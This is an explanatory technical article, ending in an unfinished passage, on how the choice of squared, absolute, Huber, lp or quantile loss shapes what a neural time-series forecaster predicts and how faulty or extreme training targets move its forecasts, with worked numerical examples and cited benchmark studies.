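# Huber, absolute, quantile and lp losses for training neural forecasters

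## Forecasting networks, residuals and the five losses

A neural forecaster is a neural network that predicts future values of a time series, such as a town's hourly electricity demand, from past values. Developers train it by minimising a loss function, which turns each forecast error into a penalty. The usual loss squares the error, which penalises big errors so heavily that a few extreme values in the training data can dominate the fit. The four main alternatives in the literature are absolute, Huber, lp and quantile loss. Under absolute and Huber loss, the penalty for a big error grows more slowly. With lp loss, the developer sets the rate of growth. Quantile loss applies different penalties to forecasts that are too low and forecasts that are too high.

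Surveys of neural forecasting have mostly grouped models by architecture. In *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) name architecture and loss function design as the two central challenges, and note that earlier surveys gave losses limited coverage.

### From past values to a forecast

The network receives the most recent L values of a series, the look-back window, and returns the next H values, the horizon. In the long-term benchmarks that Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026) describe in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, H is typically 96 to 720 steps and L is similar in length. Almost all the models they cover produce the whole horizon in one pass, which avoids the build-up of error from feeding each forecast back in as an input. Many datasets contain several parallel series, such as one for each sensor, customer or road, and each series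 is called a channel.

Training examples come from sliding the window along the history one step at a time, so neighbouring examples overlap almost completely. Away from the ends of the series, each reading appears among the targets of H training examples and among the inputs of L others. With a horizon of 96, a single extreme reading is therefore a target in 96 training examples.

Write x for the window, f(x) for the forecast and y for the value that later came in. The residual is

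r = y − f(x)

A positive residual means the forecast was too low, a negative one that it was too high. If ρ(r) is the cost of a residual and θ stands for the network's weights, training lowers the average cost over all n targets:

average loss(θ) = (1/n) Σ ρ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))

Gradient descent does this in small steps. It computes how the average loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

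new θ = θ − (learning rate) × (gradient of the average loss at θ)

*Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (2025) gives this update for squared loss. Most forecasting code uses Adam, a variant that rescales the step for each weight separately. In both versions the gradient contains the slope of ρ, so the choice of loss determines how strongly an outlier affects the weights.

### The five formulas

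The table gives the value of each loss for residuals of size 1, 3 and 10. Quantile loss has two rows because its value depends on the sign of the residual.

| Loss | Formula | Size 1 | Size 3 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | r² | 1 | 9 | 100 |
| Absolute (l1) | ∣r∣ | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Huber, δ = 1 | r²/2 if ∣r∣ ≤ δ, otherwise δ(∣r∣ − δ/2) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Quantile, τ = 0.9, forecast too low | τr | 0.9 | 2.7 | 9 |
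| Quantile, τ = 0.9, forecast too high | (τ − 1)r | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| lp, p = 1.5 | ∣r∣ᵖ | 1 | 5.2 | 31.6 |

The useful comparison is along each row, which shows how fast a loss grows with the residual. Huber loss is 0.5 at a residual of 1 and squared loss is 1, but this difference means little because multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum. Suppose a forecaster has 99 residuals of size 1 and one of size 10, all positive. The large residual contributes about half of the total under squared loss, 24% under lp loss with p = 1.5, 16% under Huber loss with δ = 1, and 9% under absolute or quantile loss.

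Huber loss has one setting, the threshold δ, where it changes from quadratic to linear. The two pieces have the same value and slope there, so the curve has no kink. Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, has one setting too, the level τ, which is the share of outcomes that should fall below the forecast. At τ = 0.9, a forecast that is too low gets nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. At τ = 0.5, the loss is the same in both directions and equals half the absolute loss.

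The setting in lp loss is the exponent p, which gives squared loss at 2, absolute loss at 1, and something intermediate between them. *TailedTS* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses p = 1/2, so a residual of 10 adds only 3.2 times as much loss as a residual of 1. When p is below 1, the loss is no longer convex, and even a linear model can get stuck in a minimum that is not the best one. This matters less for a neural network, because its weights enter the forecast nonlinearly and training is generally non-convex with any loss.

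The losses also differ in which forecast minimizes them on average. Given the window, the target can still take a range of values, described by its conditional distribution. The mean of that distribution minimizes the average squared loss, and the median minimizes the average absolute loss, as Berzal (2025) derives in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*.

Published formulas for these losses differ in scale and sometimes contain errors. Chen and colleagues write Huber loss as r² up to the threshold and δ(2|r| − δ) beyond it, which is exactly twice the version in the table. This leaves the minimum unchanged but doubles every gradient. A more serious problem appears in *A Comprehensive Survey of Regression Based Loss Functions for Time Series Forecasting*, by Jadon, Patil and Jadon (2022), which omits the absolute value sign from the linear part of Huber loss. With δ = 1, the printed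 formula gives a loss of −10.5 for a forecast that is 10 too high, so a network could lower its loss without limit by forecasting ever higher values. The survey's quantile formula has a similar error.

### Where the losses came from

Absolute loss is older than squared loss. Around 1760, Ruđer Bošković proposed fitting a line by minimising the sum of absolute deviations, a method now known as least absolute deviations. Adrien-Marie Legendre published least squares in 1805. Bošković's method was tedious to compute on larger datasets and was little used until computers became common. Huber loss comes from Peter Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992). Huber studied data that mostly follow a normal distribution but contain some contaminating values, and found highly robust estimators that lie between the sample mean and the sample median. In *Regression Quantiles*,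 Koenker and Bassett (1978) started from a minimisation problem whose solution is an ordinary sample quantile and extended it to linear models, with least absolute deviations as a special case.

### Training loss and evaluation metric

The training loss shapes the weights. An evaluation metric scores the finished forecasts on later data that played no part in training. The same arithmetic can serve for both, and papers often write "MSE" for either. Here "squared loss" and "absolute loss" always refer to training, and the following abbreviations always refer to scores:

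- MSE, mean squared error, is the average of r² over the test forecasts.
- RMSE, root mean squared error, is the square root of MSE, which brings it back to the units of the data.
- MAE, mean absolute error, is the average of |r|.
- MAPE, mean absolute percentage error, is the average of |r|/|y|. It is undefined when an observed value is zero and becomes huge when one is close to zero.
- MASE, mean absolute scaled error, is the MAE divided by the MAE of a naive forecast on the training data, where the naive forecast repeats the last value or the value one season earlier.

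Two metrics can rank the same forecasters in opposite orders. If forecaster A misses by 2 in each of five hours, and forecaster B is right in four of them and misses by 5 in the other, B has the better MAE (1 against 2) but A has the better MSE (4 against 5). A claim that one loss "beats" another is therefore incomplete without the metric.

Ait Yahia and colleagues describe the standard benchmark routine as training on squared loss and reporting both MSE and MAE. Researchers split each series in time order, standardise every channel with the mean and standard deviation of its training part, and compute the scores on that standardised scale. An MSE of 0.4 for one channel therefore equals 40% of that channel's training variance. The published figure is often an average over horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps.

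Researchers also keep the version of the network with the lowest loss on validation data. If they compute that loss with the training formula, changing the formula affects both how the network trains and which version they keep. Some differences between published scores are unrelated to the loss. Ait Yahia and colleagues point to the length of the look-back window and a data-loading bug that drops the last batch of test data. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that change only the loss and keep the code and the backbone (the network architecture) fixed.

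### The recurring datasets

A few public datasets turn up again and again, sometimes in more than one version under the same name.

- UCI electricity load: Trindade (2015), in *ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014*, supplies the consumption of 370 clients every 15 minutes from 2011 to 2014, and the "Electricity" benchmark is an hourly version with 321 clients.
- San Francisco traffic: these are occupancy rates on Bay Area freeways, where occupancy is the fraction of time that a vehicle is over the detector, as Dryad's *Caltrans PEMS highway sensor average flows by occupancy* defines it. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *PEMS-SF* (2011) has 963 sensors at 10-minute intervals from January 2008 to March 2009. The "Traffic" benchmark, according to the dataset notes in *Paloma* (2026), has 862 sensors, hourly, from 2015 to 2016.
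- ETT (Electricity Transformer Temperature): this dataset, which came out with the forecasting network *Informer* (2020), holds two years of oil temperature and six load measurements from transformers in two Chinese counties, hourly (ETTh1, ETTh2) and every 15 minutes (ETTm1, ETTm2).
- Weather: this is a year of readings (2020) of 21 variables, every 10 minutes, from a station of the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry in Germany. The "Weather" data in *Informer* are something else, hourly records from nearly 1,600 places in the United States.

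Air quality forecasting has no single standard dataset. *TEFL* (2026), for example, uses two hourly datasets from Beijing, AQShunyi and AQWan, which cover 2013 to 2017 and include the particulate measures PM2.5 and PM10.

### Faulty readings, rare events and heavy tails

All five losses depend only on the residual. A faulty sensor reading and a typhoon that produce the same residual therefore get the same loss, although a forecaster should ignore the faulty reading and perhaps learn from the typhoon. So it helps to know what caused the extreme values in a dataset.

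Some are faults. Trindade notes that in the UCI electricity data, every client has zero consumption between 1:00 and 2:00 a.m. on the day in March when the clocks go forward, and that on the matching day in October the same slot contains two hours of consumption added together. Neither value reflects actual demand in that hour. The PEMS-SF traffic data excludes 9 March 2008 and 8 March 2009 because no sensor recorded anything from 2:00 to 3:00 a.m. American clocks skipped that hour on both days, so the sensors may have been working properly.

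Road sensors also break. *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (2026) lists communication failures, missing samples, constant outputs and abnormally high values, and adds that preprocessing leaves some of these in the data as false zeros. The most extreme fault is in the Weather dataset, where, according to *CATF* (2026), the carbon dioxide series contains 50 entries of −9999 parts per million, a code for "missing", all in the training data. These entries raise the standard deviation of the series in the training data from 18.5 to 359 parts per million.

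Other extremes are real but rare. On a public holiday, the morning rush on a freeway largely disappears, so a forecaster that predicts ordinary Monday traffic will have large residuals for hours, even though every sensor is working. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, PEMS-SF leaves out public holidays. That suits the dataset's original task of inferring the day of the week from the traffic, but an operator who forecasts all year has to deal with holidays.

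For weather data, *Personalized Adapter for Large Meteorology Model on Devices* (2024) makes the same distinction between "factual" outliers, such as typhoons and heavy rain, and "non-factual" ones from malfunctioning instruments. The distinction is harder to maintain in practice. The paper's example of an outlier is a jump in rainfall from an average of 2 mm to 200 mm, which its cleaning procedure replaces by interpolation. The procedure risks removing real storms, because size alone cannot distinguish a cloudburst from a faulty gauge reading.

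A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, so an individual extreme value need not be an anomaly. Chen and colleagues plotted how often each value occurs in an air quality dataset, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and found a roughly straight decline, whereas a normal distribution would fall much faster. They report the same pattern in electricity, traffic and weather data, and take it as a reason to move away from squared loss.

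That inference is incomplete because the histograms show observed values, while a loss acts on residuals. A factory that draws a hundred times as much power as a household, at the same hours every weekday, adds a lot to the tail of the histogram but may still be easy to forecast. Heavy-tailed values make heavy-tailed residuals more likely, but checking for them requires fitting a forecaster and looking at its residuals.

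## What each loss asks the network to predict

Each look-back window in the training data comes with one outcome rather than a full conditional distribution. But different outcomes follow similar windows, and the network returns nearly the same forecast for all of those windows. The average training loss is lowest when that forecast minimises the expected loss over those outcomes. For each loss, the minimising forecast can be found with a little calculus.

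### Where the slopes balance

Write Y for the uncertain outcome after a given window and f for the forecast. The expected loss is E[ρ(Y − f)], where E stands for the average over the conditional distribution. At a smooth minimum, the derivative with respect to f is zero, which gives

E[ρ′(Y − f)] = 0

where ρ′ is the slope of the loss. Each outcome pulls the forecast towards itself with a strength equal to the slope at its residual, and at the best forecast the upward and downward pulls cancel.

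Squared loss has slope 2r in the residual r = Y − f, so an observation's influence on the forecast f grows in proportion to its distance from f. Expected loss is smallest when E[Y − f] = 0, so the best forecast is the mean of Y.

Absolute loss has a slope of 1 for every outcome above the forecast and −1 for every outcome below it, however far away. The pulls cancel when an outcome above f is as probable as one below, so f is the median. With quantile loss the pull is τ from above and 1 − τ from below:

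τ · P(Y > f) = (1 − τ) · P(Y < f)

For a continuous distribution this means P(Y < f) = τ, so f is the τ-quantile.

The slope of Huber loss equals the residual when the residual is at most δ in size, and is δ or −δ otherwise. The forecast that minimizes expected Huber loss is therefore the point at which the residuals average zero after each is capped at δ in size. Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, calls this point the Huber mean and proves that it approaches the median as δ shrinks to zero and the mean as δ grows without limit.

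For lp loss the slope has size p|r|ᵖ⁻¹, so when p is above 1 the best forecast balances the distances to outcomes above and below it, raised to the power p − 1. This forecast is the mean at p = 2, with the median as the limiting case at p = 1. As p grows large, the forecast approaches the midpoint between the lowest and highest possible outcomes. Below p = 1 the slope shrinks with distance, and the balance can occur at a local maximum of the expected loss, so it no longer identifies the best forecast.

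### Five outcomes, eight forecasts

Suppose that after a certain kind of window, a town's electricity demand in the next hour is equally likely to be 10, 11, 12, 13 or 54 megawatts.

| Loss | What balances above and below the forecast | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | Distances | 20 |
| Absolute | Number of outcomes | 12 |
| Huber, δ = 4 | Distances, each capped at 4 | 12.5 |
| Huber, δ = 20 | Distances, each capped at 20 | 16.5 |
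| lp, p = 1.5 | Square roots of distances | about 14.1 |
| lp, p = 4 | Cubes of distances | about 27.9 |
| Quantile, τ = 0.3 | Number of outcomes, weighted 0.3 above and 0.7 below | 11 |
| Quantile, τ = 0.9 | Number of outcomes, weighted 0.9 above and 0.1 below | 54 |

At a forecast of 20, the outcomes 10, 11, 12 and 13 are 10, 9, 8 and 7 away, a total of 34, and the outcome of 54 is also 34 away. For Huber loss with δ = 4, the two sides balance at a forecast of 12.5. The three outcomes below it are 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 away, a total of 4.5. Above it, 13 contributes 0.5 and 54 contributes the cap of 4, which also total 4.5.

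In this example, the Huber forecast equals the median when δ is at most 2 and the mean when δ is at least 34. Between those values it equals 11.5 + δ/4, so raising δ moves the forecast from the median toward the mean.

Absolute and quantile loss have a kink at zero, so with discrete outcomes the pulls may never cancel exactly. The best forecast is then the outcome at which the net pull changes direction. At τ = 0.9, any forecast between 13 and 54 has four outcomes below it, which pull with a combined 0.4, and one above it, which pulls with 0.9, so the expected loss keeps falling until the forecast reaches 54. At τ = 0.8, the two sides pull equally hard throughout that range, so every forecast in it, such as 14 or 50, has the same expected loss.

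Which of these forecasts is right depends on what caused the 54. If it came from a fault, such as a meter adding several hours of consumption together, real demand averages 11.5 and a forecast of 20 is always at least 7 too high. Training with absolute loss, or Huber loss with a small threshold, gives a forecast much closer to real demand.

Now suppose the 54 is a real surge, which happens in one such hour out of five. Over five of these hours the town uses 100 megawatt-hours on average, so a supplier that buys 12 for each hour ends up 40 short. The right forecast for buying energy is 20, even though demand is never close to 20 in any single hour. An engineer who needs enough capacity for nine hours in ten should plan for 54. Somebody has to decide which reading applies before choosing the loss.

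With δ = 4, the Huber forecast stays at 12.5 for any top value above 16.5. Raising the top value from 54 to 5,400 therefore leaves it unchanged, while the mean rises from 20 to 1,089.2. Taggart proves more generally that changes to the distribution more than δ away from the Huber mean don't affect it, provided they don't move probability across that boundary.

A Huber forecast usually lies between the median and the mean, but not always. For the equally likely outcomes 7, 7, 10, 11 and 15, the median and the mean are both 10, while Huber loss with δ = 2 gives 9.5. The gradient of Huber loss counts any distance greater than δ as δ. Measured from 10, this takes 3 off the distance to 15 but only 2 in total off the distances to the two 7s, so the forecast moves down.

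### Symmetric and skewed distributions

If the 54 were 14, the outcomes 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 would be symmetric around 12, and squared, absolute, Huber and lp loss would all give 12. Quantile loss would give 11 at τ = 0.3 and 14 at τ = 0.9, because at those levels it penalizes over- and under-prediction differently.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) cites a 1969 result by Clive Granger. If the loss depends only on the size of the residual and is lowest at zero, and the distribution has a continuous density that is symmetric with a single peak, then the centre of symmetry is an optimal forecast. A second version of the result allows more than one peak but requires the loss to be convex. This excludes lp loss with p below 1, whose expected value can be lower at one of two separate peaks than in the empty middle between them.

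The choice between mean and median matters when the distribution of the outcome given the input window is skewed. This is the case for rainfall, traffic delays and orders for spare parts, where the outcome can exceed the forecast by far more than it can fall short of it. As with heavy tails, a skewed histogram of the whole series is weak evidence that this conditional distribution is skewed.

### Consistent scoring

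The same reasoning applies to evaluation. Statisticians call a feature of a distribution, such as its mean or median, a functional, and a formula that scores a forecast against an outcome a scoring function. In Gneiting's definition, a scoring function S is consistent for a functional if, for every distribution in the class under study,

E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(f, Y)]

where t is the true value of the functional and f is any other forecast. It is strictly consistent if only the true value reaches the minimum. MSE is consistent for the mean, MAE for the median, and average quantile loss for the τ-quantile.

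Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset to show what goes wrong when the forecast doesn't match the score. Each value was the square of a normally distributed number whose variance changed from day to day. One forecaster knew the process and issued the true conditional mean. Another, "the pessimist", forecast 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. This happened because the conditional mean is the wrong functional for absolute error. Issuing the conditional median instead, which is 0.455 times the mean in this process, lowers the informed forecaster's absolute error to 0.86.

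Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a forecast should either disclose the scoring function in advance or name the functional to be forecast. Kolassa (2020) makes a similar argument in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition.

Gneiting also reports a theorem by Leonard Savage that, up to a constant multiplier, squared loss is the only loss that depends on the residual alone and is consistent for the mean. So a developer who needs the mean of a skewed distribution can't get it by switching to a more robust function of the residual. Huber loss with a finite δ and lp loss with any p other than 2 train the network to predict something other than the mean, however much data it has.

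That different target can still be the one people want. Taggart describes how the Australian Bureau of Meteorology came to score temperature forecasts with Huber loss. The Bureau asked its meteorologists for a single number but had no policy on whether it should be a mean, a median or something else. A team there started from what the public seemed to mind. Five errors of 1 °C were better than four perfect forecasts and an error of 4 °C. An error of 9 °C followed by a perfect forecast was better than errors of 8 °C and 4 °C, because one embarrassing miss damages the Bureau's reputation about as much as another. MAE gets the first comparison wrong, and MSE the second. Huber loss with δ = 3 °C matches both preferences, with average losses of 0.5 against 1.5 in the first comparison and 11.25 against 13.5 in the second.

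Scores that are consistent for the same functional can still rank forecasts differently. Taggart compared official and automated forecasts of Sydney's daily maximum temperature from July 2018 to June 2020, treating both as forecasts of the Huber mean with δ = 3 °C. Under ordinary Huber loss, the official forecasts were better by a statistically significant margin. Under another score that is consistent for the Huber mean but penalizes forecasts that are too high and too low unequally, the automated forecasts did better on average, though the difference was not significant. Consistency guarantees that the true Huber mean is an optimal forecast, but it doesn't determine how imperfect forecasts rank.

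*Deep Huber quantile regression networks* (Tyralis, Papacharalampous and colleagues, 2023) trains neural networks with an asymmetric version of Huber loss so that they predict the matching functional, the Huber quantile. Like an ordinary quantile, it has a level τ, but it also has separate caps on positive and negative residuals. The paper's general recipe is to choose the functional first, then train with a scoring function that is strictly consistent for it.

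### Medians that do not add up

Forecasts are often added together, for example across a grid operator's districts, a retailer's shops, or the 24 hours of a day. The mean of the total is always the sum of the individual means, but this generally doesn't hold for medians.

If the surges in the five-value example are real, a hundred districts with that distribution have an expected total demand of 2,000. Their medians sum to 1,200, which is 40% too low even though each median is correct for its district. If the surges are independent, about twenty districts will be surging in any given hour, so the actual total will almost always be far above 1,200. Huber loss reduces the shortfall to 37.5% with δ = 4 and to 17.5% with δ = 20.

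*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives a milder example, in which two series each follow a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1. This distribution is moderately skewed, starts at zero and has a mean of 2. The table compares the sum of the best forecasts for each series with the best forecast of their total, at three levels of correlation between the series.

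| Metric to minimise | Best forecast for one series | Sum of the two | Best for the total, uncorrelated | Best for the total, correlation 0.78 | Best for the total, correlation −0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| MAE | 1.678 | 3.356 | 3.672 | 3.420 | 3.828 |
| MAPE | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.674 | 1.667 | 3.556 |

The sum of the medians is 16% below the expected total. It is also below the median of the total in all three cases, so it isn't the best forecast of the total under MAE either. This second gap is smallest when the two series rise and fall together, because a high value in one is then less likely to offset a low value in the other.

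The problem is easier to see with a hundred of these gamma series, all independent. Their medians add up to about 168, but their total has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of about 14, so it will rarely be as low as 168. Adding high quantiles usually gives a figure that is too high. The 95% quantile of total demand across many sites is almost always smaller than the sum of the sites' own 95% quantiles, because the sites seldom all peak at once.

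*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts* recommends using MSE or RMSE to judge forecasts that must add up, such as store forecasts that feed a regional one, and using MAE or MASE only where the predictive distributions are symmetric. For training, this favours squared loss whenever someone will act on the total. The alternative is to train a separate forecaster on the total.

### Series that are mostly zero

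If the conditional probability of zero is above one half, the conditional median is zero. A network trained on absolute loss then minimizes its expected loss by forecasting zero, no matter how large the other values are.

The forecast is conditional on the input window. A solar farm produces nothing for more than half the hours of a winter week, but a network can predict from the window when the sun will rise, so its forecast for noon won't be zero. Forecasts of zero are a problem when the timing of the non-zero values is hard to predict, as with orders for spare parts, which forecasters call intermittent demand, or short bursts of rain.

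*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) simulates a series in which demand occurs in 30% of periods and averages 5 units when it occurs, so the mean is 1.5 per period and the median is zero. For this process, always forecasting zero has an expected absolute error of 1.5, while forecasting the mean has one of about 2.1. The mean has the lower expected squared error, at 6.45 compared with 8.7 for zero. Under Huber loss with δ = 1, the best forecast is about 0.43, which is between the median and the mean but less than a third of the mean.

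An all-zero forecast can also score best on real data, even though a shop that followed it would order nothing. *When Does Pooling Pay?*, a 2025 study of intermittent demand, found that this forecast had the lowest MASE on a dataset of online retail sales, at 1.84 against 2.08 and 2.41 for two forecasting methods. It also had the lowest MASE on the Carparts and RAF datasets, but not on Auto.

Correcting the bias can worsen the score. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026) examines a pretrained forecaster whose predictions were too low for demand across 4,558 materials, where about 70% of observations were zero. The suspected cause was partly the model's input normalisation, which centred each series on a mean that included the zeros. Centring on the mean of the non-zero values instead moved the bias from −2.52 to −0.10 and raised an estimate of how much demand the stock could meet from 0.775 to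 0.920. But MASE worsened from 0.831 to 0.948, so selecting models by MASE would have meant rejecting the version estimated to meet more demand.

Users of pretrained forecasters can run into this problem without choosing a loss themselves. TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, is a time series foundation model, meaning it is pretrained on many datasets and can forecast new series with little or no further training. It returns nine quantiles and uses the median as its point forecast. Ebrahim and colleagues tested it on simulated intermittent series with randomly drawn settings, against the Croston family of simple methods that estimate average demand per period. The best Croston method had a lower scaled RMSE than TimesFM-3 at all four series lengths. RMSE favors forecasts of the mean, so a median forecast would be expected to do worse, but the simulation can't separate this effect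 from other weaknesses of the model.

### Why percentage error favours low forecasts

Because MAPE divides by the observed value, the same error counts for more when the outcome is small, which shifts the best forecast downwards. Gneiting shows that the forecast that minimises expected MAPE is the median of the distribution obtained by multiplying the probability of each outcome y by 1/y and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one.

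For the five outcomes, the weights are 1/10, 1/11, 1/12, 1/13 and 1/54. The first two sum to more than half the total, so the best forecast is 11, one below the unweighted median. Its expected MAPE is 22.7%, compared with 22.9% for a forecast of 12 and 73% for the mean of 20. Forecasts of 11 and 12 have similar errors because the four smallest outcomes are close together. In the gamma example, where outcomes near zero are common, the MAPE-optimal forecast is 0.693, about a third of the mean.

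Another reason is that absolute percentage error is asymmetric. When demand is positive, a forecast of zero has an error of exactly 100%, whereas a forecast that is too high can have an error of 300% or 3,000%. A very low forecast is therefore the safe choice when the outcome is very uncertain. Gneiting writes that the metric "tends to support severe underforecasts" and recommends that businesses reconsider it. In three surveys published between 1995 and 2007 and collected in that paper, 44% to 52% of respondents reported using it.

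Any other weighting by the outcome also changes the best forecast. If a developer multiplies the squared loss by y to make the network fit peaks more closely, the best forecast becomes E[Y²]/E[Y]. For the five outcomes this is 34.5, well above the mean of 20. Such a network may look accurate at peaks partly because it forecasts too high the rest of the time.

### Matching the loss to the metric

The theory implies that the training loss should have the same best forecast as the evaluation metric. This means squared loss for MSE and RMSE, absolute loss for MAE and its rescaled version MASE, and, for a quantile, quantile loss at the same level.

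Benchmark studies usually train networks on squared loss and report both MSE and MAE. When the conditional distribution is skewed, no single forecast can be best on both, because the mean minimises expected squared error and the median minimises expected absolute error. If a network's MAE improves after a switch to absolute loss, the network may have learned nothing new about the series, and its forecasts may only have moved from the mean towards the median. Gneiting suggests that competitions with several metrics let participants submit a different forecast for each, and a benchmark could similarly use a separately trained network for each metric.

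But the rule concerns expected loss under the true distribution, and a network learns from a finite number of noisy examples. Its error comes partly from having the wrong target and partly from estimating that target badly. A mismatched loss can give a lower total error if it reduces the estimation error by more than the wrong target adds.

The simplest case is estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution from a large sample. Squared and absolute loss then have the same target, because the mean and median coincide. If the noise is normal, the sample median has about 1.57 times the variance of the sample mean, so squared loss is the better choice. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the median has half the variance of the mean, so absolute loss gives the more accurate estimate even when the metric is MSE. Faulty training values can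 also make absolute loss the better choice if the test data are clean, because they distort the mean that squared loss estimates.

When the data are skewed, the median differs from the mean, and more data doesn't close the gap. In the five-value example the median is 8 below the mean, so a forecaster that predicts the median has a squared error of 64 around the true mean. The sampling error of the mean does shrink with more data. The variance of a single outcome is 290, so the average of 100 independent outcomes has an expected squared error of only 2.9 around the true mean. Training windows overlap and are far from independent, so a real network needs many more than 100 of them to reach that precision, but with enough data its estimate of the mean will still be more accurate than the median.

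Some forecasting researchers doubt that matching matters much in practice. *Forecasting and loss functions* argues that it is impractical, because a single forecast has many uses, and that there is little evidence it would change how methods compare. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* found only small discrepancies between error measures in a large empirical study. However, the study averaged accuracy ranks over forecasts, and these ranks can stay almost the same even when every method's forecasts for a skewed series are too low. The result is therefore somewhat reassuring for a researcher who wants to know which method is generally better, but much less so for a planner who has to add the forecasts up.

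## How outliers in the training data move the forecast

Squared loss trains a network towards the conditional mean and absolute loss towards the median. When some training targets are faulty, the mean can move much further than the median, because a faulty target's influence grows with the size of its error under squared loss but not under absolute loss.

### One faulty target in a training step

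In gradient descent, target i contributes this much to the change in the weights:

(learning rate / n) × ρ′(rᵢ) × ∂f(xᵢ; θ)/∂θ

Here ρ′ is the slope of the loss. The last factor is the network's sensitivity, which is how much the forecast for that window changes when each weight changes. It depends on the window and the current weights but not on the target, so a fault in the target affects the step only through the slope.

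| Loss | Slope at r = 1 | Slope at r = 10 | Slope at r = 100 | Share of pull from one fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2 | 20 | 200 | 50% |
| lp, p = 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 15 | 9% |
| Huber, δ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Absolute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Quantile, τ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1% |
| lp, p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.1% |

The last column is for a batch with 99 residuals of size 1 and one faulty target with a residual of 100, all positive and all with the same sensitivity. Under squared loss, the faulty target contributes about as much to the gradient as the other 99 targets together. Huber loss caps the size of its derivative with respect to the forecast at δ, so with δ = 5 the faulty target would contribute five times as much as an ordinary target, or about 5% of the total. In a real batch, residuals of both signs partly cancel, so one faulty target can account for a larger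 share of the net gradient than the table shows.

With p = 0.5, training almost ignores targets far from the forecast. These include outliers that record real events, and ordinary targets that the network still forecasts badly early in training.

### How far a fraction of faults moves the forecast

Suppose a meter fault raises a fraction η of the targets by ε, enough to put them far above all the clean values. The faults occur at random, so the network can't predict them from the window. Under squared loss, the best forecast moves up by ηε.

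For absolute loss, the best forecast m must have half of all outcomes below it. Only clean outcomes are that low, and they make up a fraction 1 − η of the total. If F(m) is the share of clean outcomes below m, then

(1 − η) F(m) = 0.5, so F(m) = 0.5 / (1 − η)

The forecast moves from the clean median to a higher quantile of the clean data, and the formula no longer contains ε. The table shows the resulting bias for normal noise and faults of 10 standard deviations. All magnitudes are in standard deviations of the clean conditional distribution.

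| η | Squared loss | Huber loss, δ = 1 | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 3.00 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 4.00 | 1.13 | 0.97 |

With faults of 1,000 standard deviations, the values in the squared-loss column would be a hundred times larger and those in the other two would stay the same. But absolute and Huber loss only limit the damage from one-sided faults. Each fault still pulls the forecast up, so it rises until enough clean outcomes lie below it to balance the pull. Once half the targets are faulty, even the median no longer limits the damage.

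Absolute loss also has an advantage only when faults are large compared with the ordinary scatter around the forecast. If the shift is half a standard deviation and η is 0.3, the mean moves by 0.15 standard deviations and the median by almost as much. The advantage is greater when the scatter has a sharp peak, because more clean outcomes then lie close to the centre. For Laplace noise, large faults move the median by 0.08 standard deviations at η = 0.1 and 0.40 at η = 0.3.

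Quantile loss at a high level is much more fragile. For upward faults, the same argument gives F(m) = τ/(1 − η). At τ = 0.9, upward faults in 5% of targets move the forecast from 1.28 to 1.62 standard deviations above the mean. At 10%, every clean outcome would have to lie below the forecast, so the bias has no limit. Downward faults in 10% of targets do far less harm at this level, lowering the forecast only to 1.22 standard deviations above the mean.

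Faults that are equally likely to be upward or downward do not bias the mean or median of symmetric data, but they make both harder to estimate. If 10% of the targets have faults of 10 standard deviations, the variance of the sample mean is 11 times its value on clean data. The variance of the sample median is about 1.9 times that of the sample mean on clean data.

Changing the loss can't remove the bias entirely. Li and Neykov (2026), in *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression*, let an adversary inspect the data and replace up to a fraction η of the examples, inputs included. If the clean noise has finite variance but may be heavy-tailed, no method can guarantee a squared error below the order of η. If its tails are as light as a normal distribution's, the lower bound on squared error is of order η², which corresponds to an error proportional to η. For normal noise and small η, the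 median's bias is about 1.25η, which is already of that order.

### A controlled test on electricity and traffic

These calculations assume that the network finds the best forecast and that only the targets are faulty. Cheng, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *RobustTSF*, tested squared and absolute loss on real series with artificial faults. They standardised each series to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then corrupted each training reading with probability η in one of three ways:

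- Constant faults add 0.5 to the reading.
- Missing faults replace the reading with 0, which is the average of the standardised series.
- Gaussian faults add a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

Missing faults, which replace a value with 0, are harmful because 0 is far from the true value at peaks and troughs. If only the targets are faulty, and a fraction η of them are replaced, the best forecast under squared loss is (1 − η) times the clean mean. At η = 0.3, the forecast for a peak of 2 is 1.4.

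The paper's first theorem gives a condition under which constant and missing faults do no harm. Suppose that for each window, the loss measured against the clean value and the loss measured against the faulty value add up to a constant C, whatever the forecast. If ℓ is the clean loss, the expected loss with faults is

(1 − η) ℓ + η (C − ℓ) = (1 − 2η) ℓ + ηC

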